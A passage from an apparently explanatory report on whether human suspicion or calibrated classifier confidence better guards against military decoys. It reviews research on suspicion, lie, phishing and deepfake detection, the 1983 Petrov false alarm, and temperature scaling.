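It is less clear whether reinforcement learning itself causes the overconfidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of partly random outcomes, such as the results of biological experiments. GRPO made the predictions overconfident, but two other reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated models. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Removing the division fixed the overconfidence. Ma and colleagues worked with problems that have one fixed answer, so this result doesn't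 refute theirs, but it suggests that the choice of algorithm matters.

The choice of reward also affects calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) had models state their confidence after reasoning and rewarded them for stating it accurately. Calibration improved substantially and accuracy stayed high, including on kinds of questions not covered in training. When Ma and colleagues tried the same method on competition mathematics, it reduced overconfidence but also lowered accuracy somewhat. All of these reward experiments used text, so they are only indirect evidence about how a model reads a picture of a launcher.

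## The case that people notice something is wrong and hold back

People who regard human suspicion as a safeguard think that a classifier's inability to wonder who arranged a scene matters most when there is an enemy. They claim that people often sense something is wrong with a false target, sometimes before they can explain why, and that this feeling slows them down enough to check or hold fire. The evidence is better for the first claim than for the second.

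### How suspicion develops

In the model of Bobko and colleagues, suspicion starts with a cue that doesn't fit. Calhoun and colleagues, whose Air Force research built on the model, describe experiments with two kinds of cue, discrepancies and missing information. A discrepancy conflicts with what the person expected, while missing information is the absence of something that should be there. An analyst might notice that a launcher's shadow has the wrong shape, or that no tyre tracks lead to the launcher.

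The analyst is unsure what the cue means, and then thinks that someone may intend harm. The analyst withholds judgment while looking for other explanations. The vehicle could be a dummy, a wreck that someone towed there, or a real launcher that arrived before the rain. Each new piece of information can start this process again.

Many odd cues never arouse suspicion. Trust inhibits it, and Calhoun and colleagues link a trusting disposition to truth bias, the tendency to take messages as honest unless something prompts doubt. A trusting analyst may not look for signs of deception at all. Researchers in the same programme also expected suspicion to rise with the size of a discrepancy and then fall again, perhaps because people overlook tiny oddities and find glaring ones too obvious to wonder about. This was still a hypothesis when Calhoun and colleagues reported it.

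Paguirigan (2008), in *Suspicion Modeling in Support of Cyber-Influence Operations/Tactics*, an Air Force thesis, described a similar sequence for computer users. When technology they expect to be dependable and secure seems not to be, they may become suspicious, re-evaluate it, and then decide whether to trust it. He asked a focus group of military IT professionals what shapes such suspicion, and their answers included factors outside the technology itself, such as the organisation around them, the personal consequences and what other people had told them.

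Bobko and colleagues based their model on a review of earlier research, so the order of its steps is a reasonable inference that they did not observe directly. *The Law and Psychology of Suspicion and Police Decision-Making*, a Berkeley dissertation, still calls suspicion a poorly understood psychological state, even though American courts judge police stops by whether the officer's suspicion was reasonable.

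### Whether there is always something to notice

People need a cue to become suspicious. Barton Whaley, a scholar of military deception, and Jeffrey Busby argued that every deception leaves at least one, an incongruity that someone with the right knowledge and sensors could find. An imitation must lack at least one characteristic of the real object or have at least one that the real object doesn't. An inflatable launcher, for example, can have the right outline and colour and still be too light to leave ruts, or cool too quickly after sunset. Hiding a real launcher under a camouflage net also creates an incongruity, because the net breaks up the launcher's outline but is itself an addition to the landscape.

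According to the theory, an incongruity always exists, but an observer may not find it. Suppose a dummy is wrong in 3 of the 30 characteristics that an observer could check. An observer who checks 5 of them at random has a 43% chance of finding at least one fault, and checking 10 raises the chance to 72%. The odds also depend on the sensor. If the three faults are weight, heat and radio silence, an ordinary photograph can't reveal any of them, however suspicious the analyst is. So the theory mainly supports using several sources of information, whether a person or a machine examines them.

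Real objects sometimes look incongruous too. The theory is about how an imitation differs from the real thing, but an observer can only compare what they see with their idea of the real thing. A genuine launcher with a missing panel or an improvised exhaust may fit that idea less well than a good dummy does.

A more serious objection is that people explain incongruities away. An analyst who already expects a missile battalion in a valley, for example, can attribute the missing tracks to rain. Heuer, in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, applied experimental psychology to military deception and concluded that deception seldom fails when it exploits what the target already believes, because people fit discrepant information into their existing beliefs. He thought this tendency generally cancels the risk to the deceiver from security leaks and uncontrolled information channels.

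Heuer's claim about how people respond to signs of deception is compatible with Whaley and Busby's claim about what signs there are to find. In Bobko and colleagues' terms, the targets Heuer describes do look for another explanation but settle for one that leaves their beliefs intact. So the value of human suspicion depends heavily on how well the enemy knows what the observer expects, because an enemy who guesses wrong will accidentally contradict those expectations.

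### What a person can use beyond the image

A classifier that judges one image at a time can use the background, as in Shaya's radar experiments, but only as a statistical clue to the category. An analyst can also use the background to ask whether the scene makes sense, for example by checking whether a launcher has the usual crew and fuel truck and a road it could have come by.

The analyst can also think about motive, which requires seeing the enemy as someone with aims. An army that usually hides its launchers under trees has some reason for leaving one in the open on a clear day. Perhaps the crew was careless, the vehicle had broken down, or someone wanted it to be seen.

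*In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which people recalled a lie someone had told them and how they found out. They mostly learned of it from third parties (32%), physical evidence (18%), an unsolicited confession (8%) or some combination of these. Only 14.9% of the lies were discovered as they were told. About 81% took more than an hour to discover, 60% more than a day and 40% more than a week. People evidently do catch liars, but mostly by checking facts and rarely on the spot, whereas a crew deciding whether to fire at a launcher may have only minutes.

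The analyst can also seek more information by requesting another pass over the site, calling a neighbouring unit or questioning a prisoner. Engineers could give a machine some of these advantages by supplying it with data from several sensors or letting it request another image, so the contrast is clearest for a classifier that sees a single picture and must answer at once.

### Doubt without a known cause

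People may also register that something is wrong without being able to say what. The best evidence comes from research on choice blindness, in which experimenters secretly alter people's choices. In the original experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected. Some people then gave reasons for choosing it.

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, used political opinions instead, just before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. In the online version, people marked how far they agreed with 12 statements on a line from 0 to 100. The program then showed them four of their answers again. For 2,472 of the people who finished, it had moved the second and fourth answers across the midpoint, changing any agreement to a mild disagreement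 at 40 and any disagreement to a mild agreement at 60. Participants rated their confidence in each answer and then said whether they wanted to change it. Rieznik and colleagues counted participants as noticing an alteration if they wanted to change the altered answer.

People let 55% of the altered answers stand, and 816 people corrected neither of their two altered answers. Of these, 492 (60%) were less confident in the altered answers than in their two genuine ones. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection.

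Whether 60% is a strong result depends on how many people would show the pattern by luck. If the pattern is that the altered pair had the lower average, about half would. If the pattern is that both altered answers ranked below both genuine ones, one in six would, because there are six ways to choose which two of four answers rank lowest. The reported p-value, below 10⁻¹⁷¹, fits only the stricter reading.

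Even then, one in six is too low a benchmark. The program always moved answers close to the midpoint, and people tend to be less confident in mild opinions whether or not anyone has tampered with them. A fairer comparison in the same paper used genuine answers that were about as mild. Average confidence was 80.4 in those and 74.2 in the altered answers that people left alone, and it was lower in the altered answers for all 12 statements.

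Confidence did drop, but only by about six points, which is too little to flag any single answer reliably. The drop may not always have been unconscious, since some people could have noticed the change and not bothered to correct it. People were also judging their own opinions, which they knew far better than an analyst knows an enemy's equipment. That knowledge seems to have mattered, since people corrected about a quarter of the altered answers where their original opinion had been weak, and the rate rose steeply with the strength of that opinion.

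In a face-to-face version, three trained magicians stopped 56 people in the streets of Buenos Aires and secretly switched their questionnaires. The magicians then asked them to justify some of the answers, including 131 that had been altered. Participants spotted a problem with 40% of the altered answers, but they always put it down to their own mistake, and nobody suspected a trick. In Bobko and colleagues' terms, these people were not suspicious, because there was a cue and some uncertainty but no perceived malintent. The same is true of an operator who blames a strange image on a faulty sensor.

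### What prompted people who avoided a fraud

Laboratory participants have little to lose, but Junger and colleagues studied people who had something at stake. They surveyed a representative Dutch sample of 2,864 people about fraud, mostly online, during 2020. They asked those who had escaped an attempted fraud to explain in their own words why it had failed, and coded 934 answers. Respondents could give several reasons.

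| Reason for not falling for the fraud | Share of near-victims |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of fraud | 69.0% |
| Mistakes in the story | 27.9% |
| Distrust | 26.1% |
| Personal rules, such as never paying strangers | 11.7% |
| Private knowledge, such as how a relative behaves | 7.1% |
| Sought further information in some way | 7.8% |

Two of these rows fit incongruity theory well. The mistakes included a message from a bank where the person had no account and a plea for money from a supposed child to someone who was childless. One respondent who relied on private knowledge wrote, "My father would never do that". These details exposed the fraud because they clashed with facts the fraudster didn't know.

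The largest group fits the picture of suspicion less well. Junger and colleagues coded an answer as fraud knowledge when people recognised a known type of scam or its usual signs, such as typing errors, a wrong email address or a request that no bank would make. Many wrote that the message was clearly phishing, and 15% stressed how fast they had recognised it. These people matched the message to a category of fakes they already knew, as an image classifier does if its training set includes decoys. The distrust group came closest to unexplained unease. Its members said that something felt strange or unreliable, often without saying what.

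Unease also seems to have protected people less than knowledge did. Mentioning knowledge was associated with a lower likelihood of being a victim, by a factor of 0.43, while every other strategy was associated with a higher one, by a factor of 1.6 or more. This difference may be partly an artefact, because Junger and colleagues counted the other strategies only for people who hadn't mentioned knowledge. Victims mentioned knowledge less often, so more of them were counted in the other groups. The frauds that left people merely uneasy may also have been better made.

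The survey's counts suggest that the quality of the fake matters a lot. Of 558 people who had encountered phishing that year, 35 became victims, about 6%. Of 475 who had encountered fraud when buying something, 282 became victims, about 59%. Fake shops look like real ones, and their visitors already want to buy the goods. But of the 958 near-victims who described an attempt, 322 described phishing and only 34 described purchase fraud. The explanations therefore come mostly from people who had encountered fairly recognisable fakes.

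### How suspicion spreads and fades

Suspicion takes effort, which limits how long it lasts. Calhoun and colleagues report preliminary findings from an experiment with 370 participants in which suspicion rose, levelled off and then declined. The researcher had expected a decline, reasoning that people can't sustain such a demanding state for long. Busy operators may also be less suspicious from the start, since suspicion fell as mental load rose in the same programme's convoy-routing experiment.

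Another research group in the programme predicted that some people would stay suspicious after the cause had gone. They planned to disturb a web-search task with flashing screens, slow pages and stilted English, then stop the disturbances and see whose suspicion faded. They expected suspicion to last longer in people who scored higher on intelligence, neuroticism or a general tendency to be suspicious.

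Other people can also raise suspicion. In an experiment, 31 participants watched videos of students, some of whom had cheated, explaining their test scores. Participants were more suspicious after discussing the videos in a group, particularly if one member, secretly working for the experimenters, voiced suspicion. The effects were large, but the sample was small. The finding is about how suspicious people became, not whether they identified the cheaters, so a doubter in a crew might spread unfounded suspicion as easily as justified suspicion.

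### The Soviet missile warning of 1983

The story people most often tell in favour of human doubt is about a false alarm that no enemy caused. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow that received data from satellites watching American missile fields. Relations with the United States were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Shortly after midnight the system reported a missile launch, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and no missiles came. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for launches.

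Explaining his decision to the *Washington Post* in 1999, Petrov said he'd had a funny feeling in his gut, and that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew the satellite system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, although it could not have seen missiles until some minutes after launch. In 2013 he told the BBC that the alert had been suspiciously strong and clear, since it had supposedly passed nearly thirty levels of checking. He also said he had never been certain the alert was false, and put the odds at about 50-50.

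He used his view of how an enemy would behave, his knowledge of the machine's history and a second sensor, all of which a single-image classifier lacks. The satellite system was highly confident about an input that its designers had not allowed for. Under Bobko and colleagues' definition, though, he wasn't exactly suspicious, because he suspected a malfunction rather than a trick. He also didn't withhold judgment, since his duty was to report one thing or the other.

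If Petrov thought the odds were even, his choice makes more sense as a judgment about consequences than as detection. If he had wrongly called a real attack a false alarm, ground radar would have exposed the error within minutes. If he had wrongly confirmed an attack, the Soviet leadership might have launched missiles that nobody could call back. A classifier that reported 50% confidence would have reached the same answer if its decision rule weighed those consequences.

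Later doubts about the story concern whether Petrov averted a war. The false alarm itself is not in serious dispute. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision to launch required confirmation from several systems. The public account also rests largely on Petrov's own recollections, which reached a wide audience only in the 1990s, after a retired Soviet general mentioned the incident in his memoirs. Petrov's superiors at first praised him and then reprimanded him for failing to keep the log, so a full record from that night may not exist.

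### Doubts that prove wrong and doubts that change nothing

Petrov's decision to dismiss a warning is famous because the warning was false. On 7 December 1941, two radar operators in Hawaii reported a large formation of approaching aircraft. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who took the call, told them not to worry because he knew that a flight of American bombers was due from California. The aircraft were Japanese and on their way to attack Pearl Harbor. Like Petrov, Tyler used context to find an innocent explanation for an alarming signal. As Heuer describes, he interpreted the report to fit what he expected, and he didn't change his mind even though the formation was much larger than the expected flight.

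Doubting honest people can do great harm. Salerno, Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Failing to Express Emotion on 911 Calls Triggers Suspicion Through Violating Expectations*, studied callers to 911, the American emergency number. Listeners expect someone reporting a traumatic event to sound highly emotional, and may suspect a caller who doesn't of wrongdoing. Bean et al. (2026), in *From 911 Caller to Suspect*, warn that these expectations may be mistaken, and that confirmation bias can then lead from first suspicion to a wrongful conviction. As in Bobko and colleagues' model, a person notices a discrepancy and then considers ill intent, but here the discrepancy is between an innocent person's behaviour and a stereotype.

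A fair test would therefore have to record doubts before anyone knew whether they were justified. It would include doubts about genuine objects and fakes that raised no doubt, which the near-victim survey could not capture. Lie-detection studies that come closer to this find that people's confidence is only weakly linked to their accuracy.

The second claim, that unease makes people hold back, has weaker support. The 816 people in the Argentine experiment were on average less sure of the altered answers but kept them anyway. Junger and colleagues found that few near-victims checked anything. About 40% of the actual victims thought their loss might have been preventable, and their most common suggestion, at 25%, was to seek more information. Some said they should have listened to their feelings, which suggests they had noticed something and gone ahead, although hindsight can create such memories.

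Most people in these studies also lost little by holding back. Someone who deletes a suspicious message loses nothing, even if it was genuine. But a crew that waits for a second image gives a real launcher time to fire or drive away. Paguirigan notes that Air Force doctrine calls for observing, deciding and acting faster than the enemy. An enemy can exploit this need for speed by scattering enough dummies to make crews hesitate over every real launcher.

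## The case that people are poorly calibrated against deception

Petrov and the Dutch people who escaped fraud had doubts that turned out to be justified. Critics of human suspicion as a safeguard prefer experiments in which people judge a mixture of real and fake items. In many of these, people do only a little better than guessing, and their confidence poorly predicts which answers are right. If this also holds for decoys, the contrast between a doubtful human and an overconfident classifier is weaker than it looks. However, results vary widely with the material, and in some recent tests people's doubts were informative.

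### Lies

Curci, Lanciano and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview*, summarise the standard figures from Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of 206 documents and 24,483 judges. People classified 54% of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. If calling a statement a lie counts as raising the alarm, the hit rate is 0.47 and the false-alarm rate is 0.39. Sensitivity (d′) is therefore about 0.2, compared with 1.39 for the invented operator who caught 8 of 20 decoys.

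People correctly judge 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, a difference that reflects truth bias. When half the statements are lies, these rates mean that people believe 57% of what they hear. Believing people by default usually works in daily life, because most statements are honest, but it also helps liars.

*The Dark Triad and the PID-5 Maladaptive Personality Traits* (Wissing and Reinhard, 2017) found a stronger truth bias. Its 207 participants watched 14 videos of job applicants, half of whom were lying about a job they had never held, and believed 65% of the applicants. Participants who scored higher on detachment, a trait that includes suspiciousness as well as social withdrawal, believed fewer applicants. They caught more of the lies (a correlation of 0.19) but recognised fewer of the truths (−0.21), and their overall accuracy was no better (−0.02).

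People's confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy in detecting lies. DePaulo and colleagues' 1997 meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.04 between the two, so confidence accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in accuracy. This is partly because accuracy varied little. When almost every answer is close to a coin toss, even someone with perfect self-knowledge should report about 50% confidence nearly every time.

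The same meta-analysis offers some evidence that lies make people uneasy. In the studies that made the comparison, people were more confident when judging truths than lies, as if they had noticed something about the lies that didn't change their verdicts. But the difference could partly arise because people tend to feel surer when they believe someone than when they doubt them, just as people in Polyanskaya's experiment were surer when answering "yes".

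Curci and colleagues' own experiment fits this explanation. Fifty people each watched 10 videotaped interviews from a set of 20 and judged whether the speaker was lying. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy when the speaker was telling the truth, but with lower accuracy when the speaker was lying. A judge who is always more confident when believing people than when doubting them would produce this pattern without any insight into their own mistakes. Whatever the cause, the most confident reports a commander receives about a false target may be the ones most likely to be wrong.

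### Phishing emails

Two phishing experiments published in 2019 used the calibration and resolution terms of the Brier score to measure confidence separately for fake and genuine items. One involved 152 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and the other involved 98 people, mainly students and retirees, who had agreed to let researchers monitor their home computers.

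Participants played Kelly Harmon, an employee of the fictional Soma Corporation, and went through her inbox after seeing a cartoon about how to spot phishing. The researchers scored 38 emails per person, 19 phishing and 19 genuine. Participants said whether each email was phishing and rated their confidence from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%. The inbox also contained two messages meant to check that participants were paying attention. One asked readers to mark it as not phishing, but so many found it suspicious and marked it as phishing that the researchers dropped it from the analysis.

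Participants were 85% confident on average but only 67% accurate, so they were overconfident by 18 points. When they were 90% to 99% sure, they were right about 70% of the time. The researchers still described overall calibration as reasonable because the calibration term averaged 0.08, where 0 is perfect. That seems generous, since the term is a squared gap and 0.08 corresponds to a typical gap of about 28 points between confidence and accuracy. However, having only a few answers in each confidence bin inflates the figure.

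Resolution was poor, at 0.03. Even that may be an overestimate, because someone whose confidence carried no information would score nearly 0.03 by chance if they spread 38 answers over the six bins. The participants' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by rating every answer at 50%.

| | Phishing emails | Genuine emails |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration term (0 is perfect) | 0.18 | 0.09 |
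| Resolution term (higher is better) | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Share of people who judged each email correctly | 15% to 85% | mostly 60% to 90% |
| Average confidence for each email | 80% to 90% | 80% to 90% |

The averages hid a large difference between phishing and genuine emails. On genuine emails, people's confidence matched their accuracy fairly well unless they claimed to be certain. On phishing emails, they were overconfident at every confidence level above a pure guess, and when they were 90% to 99% sure, they were right only 56% of the time. Resolution was somewhat better for phishing emails, mostly because people who claimed complete certainty were right much more often than people who said they were guessing.

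The last two rows of the table are the best evidence against relying on unease. The most deceptive phishing email fooled about 85% of readers, yet average confidence never fell below about 80% for any email. The web addresses in the phishing emails were usually wrong, which was a clue, but the readers who were fooled mostly felt sure of themselves. Like the classifier that rated every image at 95%, people were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

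Unlike in the results for lies, participants were slightly more confident about phishing emails than about genuine ones, so people don't seem to be surer of genuine things in general.

People who expected worse consequences from falling for a phishing email were better calibrated on phishing emails and worse calibrated on genuine ones. The researchers attributed this to those people being more willing to call any email phishing. Other phishing studies separate this tendency from the ability to tell the two kinds of email apart.

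In the second experiment, the researchers compared these scores with the state of people's own computers and found malicious files on 84 of 93. People with better resolution were somewhat less likely to have such files (a correlation of −0.27), while calibration on its own made no clear difference. With only nine clean computers the evidence is thin, but it is consistent with the argument that resolution helps people decide which answers to act on.

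The researchers suggest that the difference between genuine and phishing emails comes from feedback. When people trust a genuine email, later replies and events confirm that they were right. When they trust a phishing email, they may not discover the theft for months, if ever, or be able to trace it to a particular message. A missile crew that destroys a good dummy could be in the same position, because the wreckage may look like a success from a distance.

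### A better result with emails

Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, found people to be better judges of themselves. The researchers gave 150 psychology students 20 phishing emails and 20 genuine ones, and asked whether they would keep each email, trash it or seek more information. The students then rated their confidence in each decision from 0% to 100% in 20-point steps.

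Average confidence almost matched average accuracy, at 74.6% against 73.9% for phishing emails and 74.0% against 78.1% for genuine ones. More confident students were also somewhat more accurate, with correlations of 0.24 for phishing and 0.23 for genuine emails. These correlations are clearly higher than the 0.04 for lies, but they leave about 94% of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

Kleitman and colleagues counted "seek more information" as a correct answer for both kinds of email, but this had little effect on measured accuracy. The students chose it only 8% of the time for phishing emails and 7% for genuine ones, and leaving those answers out lowers accuracy only to about 72% and 76%. A match between averages is also weak evidence of good calibration, as the example of the invented operator showed.

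The students rarely sought more information, which is discouraging for anyone who expects people to withhold judgment. No email prompted more than about a fifth of them to check, and the one that prompted the most checking was a phishing email that claimed to come from a university IT administrator. About 17% of their descriptions of how they would check included dangerous steps, such as clicking a link in the email, opening the attachment or replying to the sender, which would leave a suspicious person no safer than a trusting one.

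### False information about one's own choice

A deceiver may also try to influence the observer's confidence directly. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, showed 30 people a superimposed face and spiral and let them choose which to attend to. A computer estimated their choice from electrical signals on the scalp and displayed it, but on a quarter of the trials it was programmed to display the opposite. Participants knew that the display could be false. They then reported which image they had chosen and rated their confidence on a four-point scale.

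After a true display, confident reports were right 80% of the time and unconfident ones 58%, which is the usual pattern. After a false display the pattern reversed, with confident reports right 46% of the time and unconfident ones 66%. People who were highly confident after a false display had often adopted the computer's answer.

This seems to conflict with the Argentine experiment on altered political opinions, in which people were slightly less sure of answers that someone had changed. Rebouillat and colleagues offer an explanation for both results. They measured how clearly and steadily each person's brain signals favoured one image before the display appeared. When that evidence was strong, people tended to stick to their real choice. When it was weak and variable, they tended to adopt the false answer and feel sure of it. They suggest that when the evidence was intermediate, people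 accepted the false answer but with less confidence. On this account, unease depends on how much the person already knows and is least likely when they know little.

The reversal may look larger than it was. In its training phase, the computer identified people's choices correctly only about 78% of the time. When it misidentified a choice and then displayed the opposite of its guess, it accidentally displayed the person's real choice. That person would have agreed confidently, and the analysis would have counted the report as a confident error. Rebouillat and colleagues acknowledge the computer's mistakes and got the same results after excluding trials on which people might have changed their minds late, but that check can't remove every misidentified choice. These errors don't explain why people were less accurate after false displays (57%) than after true ones (71%), because the experimenters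 decided which displays to falsify without regard to the computer's guess.

The participants were also judging their own attention rather than an outside object. A military equivalent might be an analyst who has a blurred image and then intercepts a faked radio message about a missile battery. If the same process applies, the message could make the analyst more confident than the image alone justifies, and the effect would be greatest when the image is poorest.

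### AI-made faces, voices and videos

Deepfakes are images, video or audio that AI has generated or altered to pass as real. They are closer to decoys than emails are because most of the evidence is visual. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 51 experiments on still images with 13,197 participants. People were right 56.1% of the time and did better on real faces than on fake ones. In experiments that tried to improve detection, accuracy reached 62.2%. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis of 56 papers, concluded that people detect deepfakes at chance level.

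Other tests have found much higher accuracy. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies, most of them using video, and found average accuracy between 57.6% and 75.4% when researchers asked people directly whether an item was fake. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, people were about 65% accurate on both real and AI-generated faces. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports that 34% of 15,205 people got at least nine of their first ten images right, compared with about 1% expected from guessing. Detection evidently depends on how good the fakes are, and results from one set of images may not hold for another or for newer image generators.

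Much of people's reported confidence in telling real from fake may be a personal habit rather than a response to the face or voice in front of them. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, 172 people gave almost the same average confidence rating for real faces (3.75) and synthetic ones (3.73), and the ratings for voices were equally close. People who were confident about faces were also confident about voices, with a correlation of about 0.8. Their ability to detect fakes did not carry over between faces and voices as their confidence did.

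In several tests, people's confidence was well above their accuracy. *Is this real?* reviews earlier work on still faces in which people were right 60% to 65% of the time and overestimated their ability. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) played people real and synthetic voices in scenarios based on phone scams. Participants were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing, but 47% of them said they were "very confident" in at least five of their decisions. The paper explains that they relied on features of human speech that the synthetic voices had copied. Just over half said their confidence had fallen during the task.

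In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a study of audiovisual deepfakes, people's confidence was higher than their accuracy on two collections of videos. More confident people did better on one collection but not on the other. Because participants gave only one confidence rating per collection, the study can't show whether they were less sure of the videos they got wrong.

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found almost no overconfidence on average. Its 973 American participants each watched 18 short clips of everyday scenes with the sound off, half of them AI-generated, and rated their certainty after each one. They were right 62.5% of the time, and their average certainty was 63.7%. They also had almost no truth bias, since they were about as ready to call a clip AI-generated as real.

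One reason to be cautious about that match is the certainty scale, which ran from 0% to 100% even though someone guessing between two options is right half the time and should never report less than 50%. Some participants probably used 0% to mean a pure guess. If everyone did, the average rating of 63.7% would correspond to a probability of about 82%, and the participants would have been overconfident by 19 points, much like the people who judged the phishing emails. Their actual average confidence was probably between 63.7% and 82%.

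Individuals also varied widely around the average. The gap between a person's certainty and their accuracy had a standard deviation of about 20 points. The spreads that Xue and colleagues report imply a correlation between the two of only about 0.1 to 0.2. Some of this is noise, since 18 clips give a rough measure of anyone's ability. But the low correlation suggests that how sure people say they are is a poor guide to who is good at spotting fakes. More overconfident people also tended to call clips real and were more willing to share them.

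The best evidence against this view comes from *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which tested laypeople on real and synthetic photographs of the kind that might serve as legal evidence. Accuracy rose from about 30% when people rated their confidence at 2 out of 7 to 82% when they rated it at 7. Their calibration error was still 0.20, but a rule that sent low-confidence answers to someone else would have caught many of the mistakes. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) also reports a moderate correlation, 0.38, between the confidence and accuracy of 1,667 people, who were right about 85% of the time. They rated their confidence only once, after the test, so the correlation shows that people who felt surer tended to do better overall, but not whether they knew which portraits they had misjudged.

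People in the legal-evidence test could answer "unsure", and did so 5.4% of the time. The paper presents their use of this option as helpful because 64% of the unsure answers were about real photographs, which people might otherwise have called fake. But the same figure is encouraging for a deceiver, because if real photographs made up less than 64% of the set, people were less likely to answer "unsure" about a fake than about a real photograph.

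*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) describes earlier deepfake research as mixed, with frequent overconfidence but a modest positive link between confidence and accuracy in some studies. It also cites work in which game-based training improved calibration, so poor calibration may be partly correctable.

### When nobody has mentioned fakes

In most of these experiments, participants knew to look for fakes, but real deceivers don't give that warning. Somoray and colleagues also reviewed studies in which people watched manipulated videos without warning and were then asked, for example, whether they had noticed anything. Detection ranged from 0% to 83.5%, depending largely on the quality of the fake. In one experiment, people mentioned visual faults in 83% of low-quality face swaps and 44% of high-quality ones. In another, participants guessed at the purpose of the study, and none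 suggested that the video had been altered.

Telling people to look for fakes can make them too suspicious. Participants in the large image test initially called 63% of the images fake, more than the actual share of fakes. In an experiment that Somoray and colleagues describe, anger also made participants more likely to call genuine videos fake.

Thinking about the sender's motives helped some Dutch near-victims, but it can also go wrong. Somoray and colleagues cite an experiment in which people doubted a video of a politician when his words seemed out of character, whether or not the video was genuine. An enemy who really did something unusual would arouse the same doubt and could benefit from it.

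### Whether professionals do better

Evidence from lie detection suggests that experts don't know their limits any better than students and online volunteers do. Curci and colleagues cite a review by Vrij in which law-enforcement personnel were right 55.9% of the time, less than two percentage points above the general average. A later review by Vrij and colleagues found that police officers and other professionals tend to be more overconfident than laypeople and more inclined to think that people are lying. Curci and colleagues suggest that these professionals resist training because they already consider themselves experts.

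Somoray and colleagues found no effect of profession on detecting deepfakes, and in one study they reviewed, educators were easier to fool than students. Xue and colleagues found that people who rated their AI literacy more highly or used AI tools more often were more overconfident. The literacy result is partly circular because the literacy questions asked people how well they could recognise AI content, so people who overrate themselves will do so on both measures. The result for AI use avoids this problem and suggests that familiarity with a technology can raise confidence faster than skill.

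This evidence doesn't show that expertise is useless. Police officers rarely find out for certain whether a suspect lied, and few of the professionals in the deepfake studies had any reason to be good at the task. Somoray and colleagues found that people were better at detecting deepfakes of someone they knew well. An imagery analyst who has studied one type of launcher for years may have a similar advantage, at least if the fake gets some detail of that launcher wrong.

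### How much of this applies to decoys

None of these experiments asked soldiers or imagery analysts to tell real equipment from dummies and say how sure they were, so any conclusion about decoys rests on analogy. The accuracy figures are the least likely to carry over. People detect lies badly partly because lying has little visible effect on behaviour, whereas a dummy launcher differs physically from a real one, and the right sensor may detect the difference. An army can also choose its analysts, train them for months, and have several people examine the same image.

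Other differences make decoys harder to detect than synthetic faces. People do poorly on synthetic faces despite a lifetime of experience with real ones. Few analysts have seen many real enemy launchers up close, and a sensor image may be only a few dozen pixels across, which hides the details that would give a dummy away. Participants in the laboratory also knew that fakes were present, often about half the items, and could take as long as they liked. For these reasons, the experiments probably overestimate how well a hurried crew could detect decoys.

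The findings about confidence are more likely to apply, because they reflect how people judge difficulty rather than any particular kind of fake. Across many tasks, people tend to be overconfident when questions are hard and underconfident when they are easy, since their confidence changes less than their accuracy does. A good deception makes a hard question look easy because its maker copies the features that observers rely on. The observer finds them, feels sure and stops looking. The phishing emails and synthetic voices seem to have worked this way, and a decoy with the right outline, colour and radar return would too.

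By the same reasoning, poor decoys should produce the same useful doubt that people showed about the legal photographs. An analyst's confidence would then be informative when the enemy's deception is careless but misleading when it is careful, and the analyst has no reliable way of knowing which kind the enemy is using.

Feedback might improve people's calibration. Instructors can insert known fakes into an operator's normal work and report the results afterwards. This has improved vigilance among sonar operators and threat detection among baggage screeners, but whether it also teaches people when to doubt themselves is unknown. To try it, an army would need to build realistic copies of the enemy's decoys and update them as the enemy's designs changed.

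## Building doubt into classifiers, and whether it survives an attacker

Engineers routinely use feedback to correct a classifier's confidence, though nobody knows whether feedback teaches people when to doubt themselves. The engineers run the classifier on images whose true categories they know, compare its confidence with its accuracy, and adjust the calculation that produces the confidence. The correction then applies to every copy of the program and doesn't wear off over long hours of use. Human confidence is harder to adjust, because the people who judged AI-generated clips varied so widely in overconfidence that a correction suited to one person would have been wrong for another.

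People who favour engineered doubt claim that a classifier can give a low confidence score, or no answer, on inputs it is likely to misread, and that engineers can measure how often it does so. They don't claim that it can reason about an enemy's motives. Their claims hold for many kinds of unfamiliar input. The difficulty in war is that every method below learns from a sample of past images, and an opponent chooses some of the next ones.

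### Correcting the confidence afterwards

Recalibration adjusts a trained network's confidence without changing the network itself. The simplest version, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by one number $T$ before applying softmax. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled images kept out of training. In the earlier example, scores of 4, 1 and 0 for launcher, truck and building gave a launcher confidence of 93.6%. With $T = 2$, the probabilities become 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0%. The answer is still "launcher", so accuracy doesn't change.

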